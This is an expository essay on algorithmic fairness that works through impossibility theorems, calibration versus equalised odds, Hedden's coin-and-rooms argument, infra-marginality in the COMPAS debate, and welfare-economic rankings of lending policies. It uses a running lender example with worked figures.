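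The lender's numbers are enough to show why. When scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay, which is 620 in A and 380 in B. Now suppose the other two conditions held as well, so that would-be defaulters averaged x in both groups and people who would repay averaged y. The totals would have to satisfy

380x + 620y = 620 (group A)

620x + 380y = 380 (group B)

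The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the lender gives a score of 0 to everyone who would default and 1 to everyone who would repay. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for deciding who gets a loan. More informative scores can also meet the conditions, but equal base rates don't guarantee that they will.

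The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software, and it holds even if no one has discriminated. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of a person's risk must be skewed for one sex, give healthy men and healthy women different average scores, or give male and female carriers different average scores.

Some pairs of criteria are compatible. The lender could meet statistical parity and predictive parity together by approving 300 high scorers in each group. It could not usefully combine statistical parity with equalised odds. Under equalised odds, groups with different base rates have different approval rates unless the lender approves people who would default as often as people who would repay.

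A lender can also satisfy both calibration and equalised odds by applying calibration to its scores and equalised odds to its decisions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) credits this possibility to Reich and Vijaykumar. Suppose the lender keeps its calibrated scores but approves a random 550 of A's 700 high scorers, all 300 of B's high scorers, and a random 150 of B's low scorers. The true positive rate is then 71% in both groups and the false positive rate is 29%. But 80% of A's borrowers would repay and only 60% of B's, and people with the same score would have different chances of a loan depending on their group.

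### What the theorems leave open

Both results rule out meeting the criteria exactly at the same time, but neither implies that narrowing one gap always widens another. Suppose the lender returns to its original policy and then rejects 210 of A's high scorers at random.

| Rate | Before: A and B | After: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90.3% and 63.2% | 63.2% and 63.2% |
| False positive rate | 36.8% and 9.7% | 25.8% and 9.7% |
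| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 20% and 20% | 45% and 20% |

One gap closes, another narrows and predictive parity still holds. But 168 people in A who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in B gains one. Philosophers call this levelling down. A new gap also opens among the refused applicants, whom predictive parity does not cover.

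Elzayn and Goldin worked out how such gaps are related in general. Their identity covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. It involves three gaps: in average scores among people with the outcome, in average scores among people without it, and in actual outcomes among people with the same score. Each gets a weight, which is larger where there are more people and the groups are more evenly mixed. The weighted sum is

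score's mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

The lender's mean squared error is 0.16. This is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Group A supplies 62% of the people who would repay and 38% of those who would default, so the total, which Elzayn and Goldin call the "total unfairness budget", is 0.16 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 0.0384. Since the lender's scores are calibrated in each group, the third gap is zero, and the first two are 0.163 each. If better data let the lender give scores of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, with the same base rates and calibration in each group, the total would fall to 0.0216 and the first two gaps to 0.092 each.

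If accuracy and base rates stay fixed, reducing one gap raises the total of the others. But each gap is positive or negative depending on which group it favours, so a gap favouring A and a gap favouring B can shrink together. Two large gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in the sum, so a small total does not prove that the gaps are small. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness adjustments mostly exchanged one kind of gap for another, and that adjustments which reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. This suggests that accuracy conflicts with fairness less than people often assume, at least for the gaps in their sum.

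A practitioner may accept near-equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small differences between groups in the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV. On five real datasets, they found that many possible models stayed within these limits on all three measures, even when base rates differed moderately. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs to reduce violations of statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time, and reported little loss of performance.

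Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem that seems to contradict these findings. Under this version, scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. By their formula, if the conditions may be off by 1%, the base rates can differ by at most about 10 percentage points unless prediction is nearly perfect. If the conditions may be off by 5%, the base rates can differ by almost 32 points, more than the 24 points between A and B. The approximate theorem is therefore restrictive when the tolerance is very small, but it excludes little at the tolerances of 2%, 5% or even 10% that Bell and colleagues think may be acceptable in practice.

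It also matters whether a tolerance is measured as a difference or a ratio. Bell and colleagues found that near-equality was often easier to achieve when an institution had few places to fill. Suppose the lender has money for only 100 loans and gives 62 to high scorers in A and 38 to high scorers in B. The true positive rate is 8% in both groups, PPV is 80% in both, and the false positive rates are 3.3% and 1.2%. Every gap is about two percentage points or less, because so few applicants get a loan. Yet an applicant who would default is still 2.7 times as likely to get a loan in A as in B, as the identity requires.

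*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the best available trade-offs between approximate fairness and predictive power, and finds that the more base rates differ between groups, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive power. It also proves that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify a classifier as fair.

### Replacing calibration with something weaker

Another response is to replace one of the conflicting criteria with a weaker one, but many weaker forms of calibration are still too strong to avoid the conflict. The philosopher Benjamin Eva's "base rate tracking", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the difference between the groups' average scores to match the difference in their base rates, which is 0.24 for the lender. If people who would repay have an average score of y in both groups, and people who would default have an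 average score of x, the groups' averages differ by 0.24 × (y − x). This equals 0.24 only if y − x = 1, which again means perfect prediction.

Spanning is a weak enough criterion to avoid the impossibility. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. Every calibrated score satisfies spanning. A score that overrates or underrates a whole group does not, as would happen if the lender gave everyone in B a score below 0.38.

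Spanning is compatible with equalised odds in the form that Kleinberg and colleagues use, which requires both groups to have the same average score among people with the same outcome. If everyone approved under the lender's equalised-odds policy above gets a new score of 0.8, and everyone refused gets 0.2, then people who would repay average 0.63 in both groups, and people who would default average 0.37. The base rates of 0.62 and 0.38 both lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so spanning holds.

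The new score no longer means the same thing in both groups. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a repayment rate of 80% in A and 60% in B, and a score of 0.2 corresponds to 40% in A and 20% in B, so a loan officer would again have a reason to look at an applicant's group.

Spanning is also a weak condition. One score of 0 and one of 1 in each group would satisfy it, whatever scores everyone else got. Its proponents offer it only as a necessary condition, and reply that equalised odds would rule out most attempts to exploit it. But scores can meet both criteria while containing no information about repayment. If the lender tossed a coin for each applicant and assigned a score of 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly, everyone's expected score would be 0.5 regardless of group or outcome, and the scores would meet both criteria apart from chance variation. Equalised odds can be combined with spanning, which preserves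 something of calibration but not the reliability that Northpointe was defending.

### When people respond to the classifier

The theorems take base rates as given. In some settings people can change their behaviour in response to how an institution will classify them, and then the base rates depend partly on the classifier. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model this case. Each person chooses whether to comply with some requirement, such as a tax rule, and complying has a personal cost c. The classifier sees only a noisy signal of what the person did. A favourable decision is worth r more to the person than an unfavourable one, and Penn and Patty call r the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person complies if

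c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The institution first adds some randomness to its decisions, as the lender did above, so that both groups have the same error rates. It then sets r separately for each group so that the same share of each complies. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the two confusion matrices are identical, so predictive parity holds along with equalised odds. Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always do this without discouraging compliance in either group.

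The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In the paper's first example, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y. With no incentive, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. If the error rates are the lender's 71% and 29%, the stakes must be higher for Y than for X by 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. A classifier half as good at distinguishing the two kinds of behaviour would need a difference twice as large.

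Equal compliance requires unequal stakes when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, as Y's are here. In other cases, equal stakes can sometimes be enough. If X's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, equal and fairly high stakes bring compliance to 84% in both groups. But if X's costs have that spread and Y's are centred on −1, equal stakes produce equal compliance only when the institution rewards people for breaking the rule. Compliance then falls to 16% in both groups, from 50% in X and 84% in Y.

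This way around the theorems works only under narrow conditions. People must know roughly how the classifier works and still be free to choose how they act when it matters. Penn and Patty think this is plausible for taxes, regulation and eligibility for benefits. It is not plausible for a medical diagnosis or a criminal record, so the approach offers little help with a score like COMPAS to the extent that the score depends on a defendant's past. For the lender, the approach would apply only to the extent that applicants could improve their ability to repay before applying. The institution must also be able to set different stakes for each group, and it needs a good idea of costs it cannot observe to set them correctly.

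The model also does not specify where the higher stakes come from. Behaviour depends only on the difference between the two outcomes, so an institution could raise the stakes for Y with either a larger reward or a harsher penalty. With a true positive rate of 71%, 29% of the people in Y who complied would still get the unfavourable decision. If the institution had chosen the harsher penalty, they would be punished more severely than people in X who had also complied and been misclassified.

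## Is any of the criteria necessary for a fair decision?

The impossibility theorems pose a moral problem only if fairness requires the criteria that conflict. If fairness does not require equal error rates, the lender who satisfies calibration but not equalised odds may have done nothing wrong. Hedden (2021) defends roughly this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He examines eleven statistical criteria and concludes that none is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups.

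### People, coins and rooms

A criterion is not necessary for fairness if a perfectly fair predictor can violate it. People disagree about whether any real predictor is perfectly fair, so Hedden uses a hypothetical one. His argument has five steps.

1. Each person receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each coin's label gives its chance of landing heads.
2. Each person then goes to one of two rooms, again at random.
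3. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor takes the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.
4. This predictor is perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which is plainly the relevant fact, and it ignores the room. No other method would do as well on average.
5. It can nevertheless violate every criterion except calibration, so the others are not necessary for fairness.

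For step 5, suppose Room 1 has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room 2 has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly their labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| Measure ("positive" means heads) | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
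| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

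Ten criteria each require the two rooms to be equal in one of these rows, and all ten fail. (The last row is Thorndike's ratio from 1971, which has a modern counterpart in a 2017 paper by Thomas Miconi that Hedden cites.) Calibration holds, and must hold in this set-up, because a coin's label is its chance of landing heads. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, so the failures do not result from unequal base rates, which the impossibility theorems assume.

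Hedden replies to the objection that nothing is at stake in guessing coin tosses by arguing that, even with prizes and penalties attached to the predictions, the predictor would not treat anyone worse because of their room. He adds that if unfairness appears only when somebody acts on a prediction, it is natural to call the action unfair rather than the prediction. This limits what his argument can show about lending, because he is defending scores, and a lender could still use fair scores to make unfair decisions.

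He also offers a version without coins. It works with any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and any perfectly calibrated score for that behaviour, and it again assigns people to rooms at random. People's credit histories, good or bad, may result from serious injustice. Even so, the score is not unfair to anyone on account of their room, and it can violate the same ten criteria.

### Can rooms stand in for social groups?

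Dividing those 40 people at random into two rooms of 20 would have about a 1 in 69 billion chance of producing this exact split. Smaller gaps between the rooms would be common, but they would shrink as the rooms grew. Hedden states his criteria in terms of expected rates so that luck does not count as a violation, and before anyone enters a room, the expected rates are the same for both. A defender of error-rate criteria could therefore say that the predictor violates them only by chance. The best reply is probably that the random draw does not matter. If an organiser deliberately sent everyone with a clear-cut coin to Room 1, the predictor would still only read labels, and it is hard to see whom its predictions would wrong.

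Differences between social groups do not arise by chance or from an organiser's choice, as differences between rooms can. Hedden grants that race and gender, unlike rooms, are bases of historical oppression and influence both how people behave and what data exist about them. He also grants that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk. He replies that a single fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary. That is correct if "necessary" means necessary in every possible case, but it leaves open whether a criterion is necessary for some narrower class of predictions that includes the ones people argue about.

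In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) try to identify a class of decisions for which one of the criteria is necessary. You can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a tool like COMPAS relies on what happened to similar defendants. An insurer could use either kind of evidence, setting a driver's premium from the driver's own record or from the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging a person by other people's conduct fails to treat that person as an individual, and that this is wrong unless something outweighs it, such as a large public benefit. The benefit might be enough to excuse it only if the harm of misclassification falls proportionately on different groups, which might require equalised odds.

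Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden's coins give no reason to rule equalised odds out, and they do not say which criterion would make the harm proportionate. Their premise about individuals is contested. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer holds that even individualised evidence depends on generalisations. Jorgensen, writing about crime statistics, argues that the right to be treated as an individual is compatible with statistical prediction if people can anticipate which variables will count against them and act to avoid them. Their reply also seems not to apply to Hedden's version without coins, because a calibrated default score may well be based on other people's data. Viganò and colleagues could call that score wrong in one respect, but the wrong would not depend on which room anyone is in.

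Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, object instead to the artificial setup of Hedden's rooms example. They agree that Hedden's predictor is not unfair, because its uneven performance is a statistical accident in a world with no background injustice and nothing at stake. But if the game is repeated under the same conditions, with benefits and burdens attached, it starts to look less fair, and adding a history of injustice makes it look worse. Lazar and Stone reject the assumption that a verdict reached without these features carries over to the real world.

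They propose a principle that applies only where there is such a history. A model is just only if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups cannot improve without a disproportionate decline for advantaged groups. Error rates need not be equal, but underperformance is wrong if the designer could have avoided it, and more seriously wrong if the cause is itself objectionable or the institution is powerful. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, partly because its makers treated the way cameras capture lighter skin as normal.

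Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make a related procedural argument that, under structural injustice, an algorithm cannot on its own model well enough which cases are relevantly alike. Two applicants with the same score might not be alike if one of them was refused the cheap credit that would have built a better record. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two crime-forecasting algorithms that both track crime patterns and both spread their harms unevenly. Relying on historical data shaped by injustice seems especially troubling, but the paper argues that no prevailing theory, including Lazar and Stone's account of predictive justice, fully explains why the two algorithms seem morally different.

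Hedden's argument therefore refutes the claim that fairness in itself requires equal error rates. Whether a gap in error rates between real social groups is unfair depends on why the gap exists.

### Infra-marginality

One common cause of such gaps involves no wrongdoing by the decision-maker. The coin predictor makes more mistakes in Room 2 because Room 2 is full of borderline cases. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the point at which a decision changes, such as the lender's score of two thirds. Einhorn and Bass's 1971 test compares only people at the margin. Error rates also include people far from it, so they depend on how each group's members are spread on either side.

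The lender applies the same cut-off to both groups, so the whole gap in true positive rates, 90.3% against 63.2%, arises because a larger share of group A's good borrowers score 0.8.

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that gaps in error rates reflect how risk is distributed more than the quality of decisions. When one group of defendants has a higher false positive rate, that rate alone cannot show whether a judge is detaining its members at a lower level of risk, which would be discrimination, or whether the group simply has a higher base rate.

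Corbett-Davies and Goel also reject two common interpretations of a high false positive rate. One is that the tool must have poorer information about the group. They built a model to predict arrests for violent offences, using the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. They measured its accuracy by how often it ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, where guessing would score 50%. The model scored 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. This lowered the false positive rate, which matched the white rate only once accuracy was down to 57%.

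The other reading, that a group with a lower false positive rate is better off, can be wrong because arresting more of the group can lower the rate. Suppose again that the lender's figures describe defendants and that a judge detains everyone who scores 0.8. In A, the false positive rate is 140 out of 380, or 36.8%. The police then arrest another 1,000 people in A for minor drug offences, all of whom score 0.2 and go free before trial. Of these, 800 would not be rearrested, so the rate falls to 140 out of 1,180, or 11.9%. The judge still wrongly detains the same 140 people, and 1,000 more people have been arrested.

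This critique assumes that the scores reflect true risk and that each kind of error does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that either assumption can be false. Biased records are a particular difficulty because the resulting errors do not show up in the records themselves, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) notes. A gap found by an auditor may result from infra-marginality, biased records or a double standard.

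A further weakness is that the spread of a group's scores around its average depends on what the lender chooses to measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that available data usually leave designers little room to change the spread. That is often doubtful in lending, since a lender can ask for more documents or buy more data. Several arguments for taking error rates seriously start from this ability to collect more information.

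### The case for error rates

Most philosophers who defend error rates make a more modest claim than the one Hedden attacks. Any imperfect rule must trade false positives against false negatives, and the balance implies a view of how bad each error is. Fairness requires applying the same view to every group. So if a court's errors lean towards jailing harmless people in one group and freeing dangerous people in another, we may suspect that the court cares less about the first group's liberty. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses the ratio of false positives to false negatives in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks unequal ratios suggest unfairness but don't constitute it, because the ratio also varies with the base rate.

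Her caution is justified in the lender's case. The lender uses one cut-off for both groups, worked out from one set of costs, yet the ratio is 2.3 to 1 in A and 0.4 to 1 in B. Anyone who saw only these numbers would guess that the lender gives A's applicants the benefit of the doubt. The ratio gives an outsider grounds to ask for an explanation, and the lender can answer by pointing to its single cut-off.

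Babic and Johnson King (2025) ground the same test in the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they treat differences in the ratio as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which stands unless someone explains it away. Equal care is an attractive ideal, but the ratio measures it imperfectly. A lender that neglected group B's data might increase both kinds of mistake for that group by the same proportion, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

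Grant's argument is harder for the critics to answer. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, even when they are good risks themselves. Someone in a poor neighbourhood who would certainly repay may have no way to prove it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". More than a third of the people in B who would repay the lender are in this position. Infra-marginality explains why the true positive rates differ, but it does not answer these applicants' complaint, because they object to the fact the explanation relies on, that so many good borrowers in B have low scores.

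*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) finds in credit data that an algorithm using only financial features, without data on group membership, favours people from groups with higher average creditworthiness. When a lender knows little about applicants, its estimates stay close to the average for people with similar records, and that average is lower where disadvantage is common. The paper also finds that where lending standards are selective, gathering more information can make creditworthy people in the lower-scoring groups more likely to get loans.

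Suppose the lender obtains rent records for B's 700 low scorers and uses them to identify 150 people, of whom 120 would repay. Of the remaining 550, only 20 would repay. The 150 now score 0.8 and get loans under the same cut-off as everyone else. The true positive rate in B rises from 63.2% to 94.7%, 80% of borrowers in B still repay, and the lender earns more. If the records cost little, the original gap was avoidable in Lazar and Stone's sense, although the lender never applied a double standard. The gap in true positive rates was a good reason to look for such records, but it did not guarantee that they existed.

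Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, although his position is sometimes grouped with these. On his view, fairness requires giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error, so if a mistake harms one group more, the institution should set a different threshold for that group. Bail set too high, for example, may be a greater burden on people who are already poor. In the lender's case, if a good loan to someone in B did 1.5 times as much good, the cut-off for B would fall from two thirds to 2 / (1.5 + 2), or 57%. Nobody in B scores between 57% and 67%, so weighing the harms equally would change no decisions and would leave the error rates as unequal as before.

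### The case against calibration

The coin example does not show that calibration is unnecessary for fairness, but calibration is still not a good safeguard against discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that refuses Black applicants on purpose by scoring people only on their postcode. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. If Black and white residents of each postcode repay at the same rate, the bank's scores are still calibrated.

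The lender could do the same with its 2,000 applicants. Suppose 800 people in A and 200 in B live in the north, where 70% of each group would repay. The other 200 in A and 800 in B live in the south, where 30% of each group would. The lender ignores everything else it knows about the applicants and gives each northerner a score of 0.7 and each southerner a score of 0.3.

| | Individual scores | Postcode scores |
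|---|---|---|
| Calibrated in both groups? | Yes | Yes |
| Loans to A and B | 700 and 300 | 800 and 200 |
| True positive rate in A and B | 90.3% and 63.2% | 90.3% and 36.8% |
| Lender's profit, where a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 2 | 400 | 100 |

The cut-off is still two thirds, so the lender rejects every southerner, including about 133 people in B whose individual score was 0.8. The lender gives up three quarters of its profit to exclude them. An honest but inexperienced designer could produce the same scores by leaving out useful variables. Neither calibration nor a common threshold would reveal the problem, whereas the fall in B's true positive rate would at least give a reason to investigate. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

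Hu (2025) challenges the usual argument that calibration is necessary because a score should mean the same thing for everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, she argues that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for all the other groups its subjects belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. Suppose half the people who score 0.8 in each of the lender's groups, A and B, are women, and that 90% of these women would repay but only 70% of the men. Then 80% of the people with that score would repay in both A and B, so the score is calibrated for those groups, but it understates women's repayment rate and overstates men's.

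One could reply that calibration matters only for socially significant groups, which Benjamin Eva says are likely to be the ones that interest us. But deciding where the criterion applies then requires a social judgement, and an argument about arbitrary rooms gives no basis for one. The coins avoid Hu's problem because, unlike with real scores, nothing anyone could know before the toss would improve on the label. The score is therefore calibrated for any groups one could form in advance.

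Calibration can also clash with the idea that a predictor should ignore group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in the first room land heads 10% of the time and coins in the second 30%. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everybody in the first room and 0.3 for everybody in the second. He would rather let the predictor use group membership than give up calibration. Someone who thinks it is wrong to judge people by their group could just as easily give up calibration instead.

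Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on who uses the score and for what. They count a practice as unfair if it treats members of a socially significant group worse because of their membership and, when repeated, leaves the group worse off. In their first case, Ann and Bob use a film service whose scores are meant to give the probability that they will enjoy a film. Watching a good film is worth 1 to them, watching a bad one −1 and not watching 0, so they should watch whenever the probability is above 0.5. The scores are accurate for women and wrong for men. Bob therefore watches some films he should have skipped and misses others he would have liked, and men in general end up worse off.

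Equal error rates would not protect him. Suppose men and women are wrongly steered towards films equally often, but the men had a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women had a 40% chance. The expected loss per mistake is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In the second case, a judge sees only "high risk" or "low risk" and decides on parole. The people who can suffer discrimination are now the prisoners, who don't use the score. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended. If men and women who would not have reoffended are equally likely to stay in prison, they argue, neither sex is worse off, even though the ratings are not calibrated.

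That conclusion depends on averaging only over people who would not reoffend. Suppose the lender's equalised-odds policy from earlier were a detention policy. The false positive rate would be 29% in both groups, but B would suffer more per head. The judge would wrongly detain 110 of every 1,000 defendants in A and 180 of every 1,000 in B, because B has more people who would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz's wider point can still hold, since a judge who equalised wrongful detentions per head would have no reason to expect calibrated ratings as a result. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reaches a similar conclusion about calibration, arguing that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring amounts to unfair bias, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

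### Where the two sides agree

Both sides treat unequal error rates as possible evidence of unfairness. Hedden says the strength of that evidence depends on base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group has. Lazar and Stone accept that innocent infra-marginality makes a gap less serious. The two sides still disagree about how often real gaps are innocent, which is a question about particular datasets.

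They also agree on judging predictions separately from the decisions people base on them. Hedden compares a fair score to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. The better remedy may be to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes. Similarly, a lender could keep its scores and change its thresholds, or a government could address the poverty behind the low scores. Lazar and Stone worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* likewise treats biased predictions and unjust allocations as separate problems that need different solutions.

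The separation is less strict in practice. Designers often cannot control taxes or thresholds, and Hedden allows that there may then be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair. He and a defender of error-rate criteria could recommend the same change to a lender and disagree only about whether the old scores were unfair.

Finally, neither side thinks a rate alone can show how badly anyone has been harmed. Hedden says the harm depends on what each outcome is worth to the people affected. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, which also depends on the surrounding organisations and politics. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues recommend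 treating an algorithm as a policy and directly comparing the consequences of the alternatives.

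## What would welfare economics ask instead?

Welfare economists use a social welfare function to rank lending policies by everyone's utilities. They don't require any rate to be equal across groups. A gap in approval rates matters to them only if it changes how well people's lives go.

### Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin rankings

Write w1 to wN for the well-being of N people under some policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) compares several ways of ranking policies from these numbers. A utilitarian adds them up:

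w1 + w2 + … + wN

A prioritarian first applies a function g that always rises but gets flatter, so that the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off:

g(w1) + g(w2) + … + g(wN)

Under maximin, only the well-being of the worst-off person counts:

min(w1, w2, …, wN)

Suppose a policy takes 3 units of wellbeing from someone at 10 and gives them to someone at 2, leaving them at 7 and 5. A utilitarian is indifferent because the total is the same, while a prioritarian sees an improvement.

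The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to prioritarianism in 1991 with a case he took from Thomas Nagel. A parent can move to the city, where a sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb that would suit a healthy child. Parfit set the children's welfare at 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the sick child in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because total welfare is higher there (34 to 30), while a follower of maximin chooses the city because the worse-off child does better there (10 to 9).

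A prioritarian could choose either, depending on g. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) uses a family of functions called alpha-fairness, in which a person with utility u contributes u^(1 − α) / (1 − α) to the total, or log u when α is 1. (This α is unrelated to Yeom and Tschantz's.) Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian sum, and the ranking approaches maximin as α grows. For Nagel's children, α = 1 still favours the suburb and α = 2 favours the city, so two people who both give priority to the worse off can disagree about which to choose.

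### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances, but not which person they are. The chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, and so picks the policy with the highest average utility.

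Rawls's veil hides much more. His choosers don't know their race, wealth, talents or values, or the particular facts of their society, and he denied them any basis for estimating probabilities. He argued that they would follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thought this was reasonable when the odds are unknown, when the safest option is good enough that gains above it matter little, and when every alternative could turn out intolerably. He later said that the condition about unknown odds mattered least.

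Liang and Lu describe the disagreement as one about attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral person behind the veil is a utilitarian, and a risk-averse one gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, with g as the square root, utilities of 2 and 2 rank above utilities of 1 and 3, although both add up to 4. Maximin is the limit of extreme risk aversion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that such caution leads to absurd decisions. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also rejects Rawls's conclusion, and notes that much of the debate has been about whether Rawls can plausibly withhold probabilities from the choosers. Moehler (2018) thinks it is a mistake to treat this as a technical question about decisions, because he reads Rawls as leaving out the probabilities on moral grounds,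 to prevent a total from hiding one person's losses.

### The lender's payoffs

As in the postcode example, a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 2. The lender's original policy of approving everyone who scores 0.8 earns 280 from A and 120 from B. To meet statistical parity with the same number of loans, it could approve 500 people in each group. It would then turn away 200 high scorers in A and approve 200 low scorers in B. On average, each rejected high scorer would have earned it 0.4 and each new borrower would lose it 1.4, so its profit would fall from 400 to 40.

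The effect on applicants depends on how much a loan helps or harms them. Suppose in one case that a borrower gains 2 by repaying and loses 3 by defaulting, perhaps because default means losing a home. In another case, suppose a loan is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, whether or not they repay. A refusal is worth 0 in both cases.

| | 700 loans in A, 300 in B | 500 loans in each group |
|---|---|---|
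| Lender's profit | 400 | 40 |
| Welfare of A and B, if repaying is worth 2 and defaulting costs 3 | 700 and 300 | 500 and −100 |
| Welfare of A and B, if any loan is worth 1 | 700 and 300 | 500 and 500 |

In the first case, a low scorer who gets a loan can expect to lose 2, since 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2. Group B therefore loses 400 in total from the 200 extra loans. Parity leaves both groups worse off on average, and the lender too, so someone who ranks policies by group welfare has no reason to want it.

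In the second case the applicants' total is 1,000 under either policy. A utilitarian who counts only applicants is indifferent, while a prioritarian who applies g to each group's average prefers parity, because 0.5 and 0.5 is a more equal division than 0.7 and 0.3. But prioritarians usually apply g to individuals. If everyone starts from the same level, a prioritarian who does so is also indifferent, because each policy leaves 1,000 people with a loan and 1,000 without. If everyone in B starts out poorer than everyone in A, moving a loan from A to B is always an improvement, so the prioritarian would give all 1,000 loans to B rather than stop at parity.

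Counting the lender's profit changes the answer again. If a unit of profit matters as much as a unit of an applicant's welfare, the original policy has the higher total, 1,400 to 1,040, even when any loan is worth 1. Parity would have the higher total only if a gain to someone in B counted more than 2.8 times as much as a gain to anyone else. Whether profit deserves equal weight depends partly on who receives it, since a credit union's members may be much poorer than a bank's shareholders.

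If defaulting lowers a borrower's utility by 3, maximin leads to the strange conclusion that a lender should lend to nobody, because the worst-off person under any realistic lending policy is a defaulter. Applying maximin to expected utilities avoids this conclusion, since high scorers expect to gain 1. Lending only to them then ties with lending to nobody, because the worst-off applicants expect 0 in both cases. Leximin, a variant that breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, ranks lending higher. Rawls's argument gives little support for using maximin here anyway, because he was choosing the basic institutions of a society and because a lender has good estimates of the odds.

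### People outside the decision

Lending decisions also affect people other than lenders and applicants. Suppose taxpayers guarantee the loans and cover the loss of 2 on each default. The lender then earns 800 and taxpayers lose 400 under the original policy, compared with 680 and 640 under parity. The overall totals are still 400 and 40, but the lender no longer has a reason to refuse anyone. If it approved all 2,000 applicants, it would earn 1,000 and taxpayers would lose 2,000.

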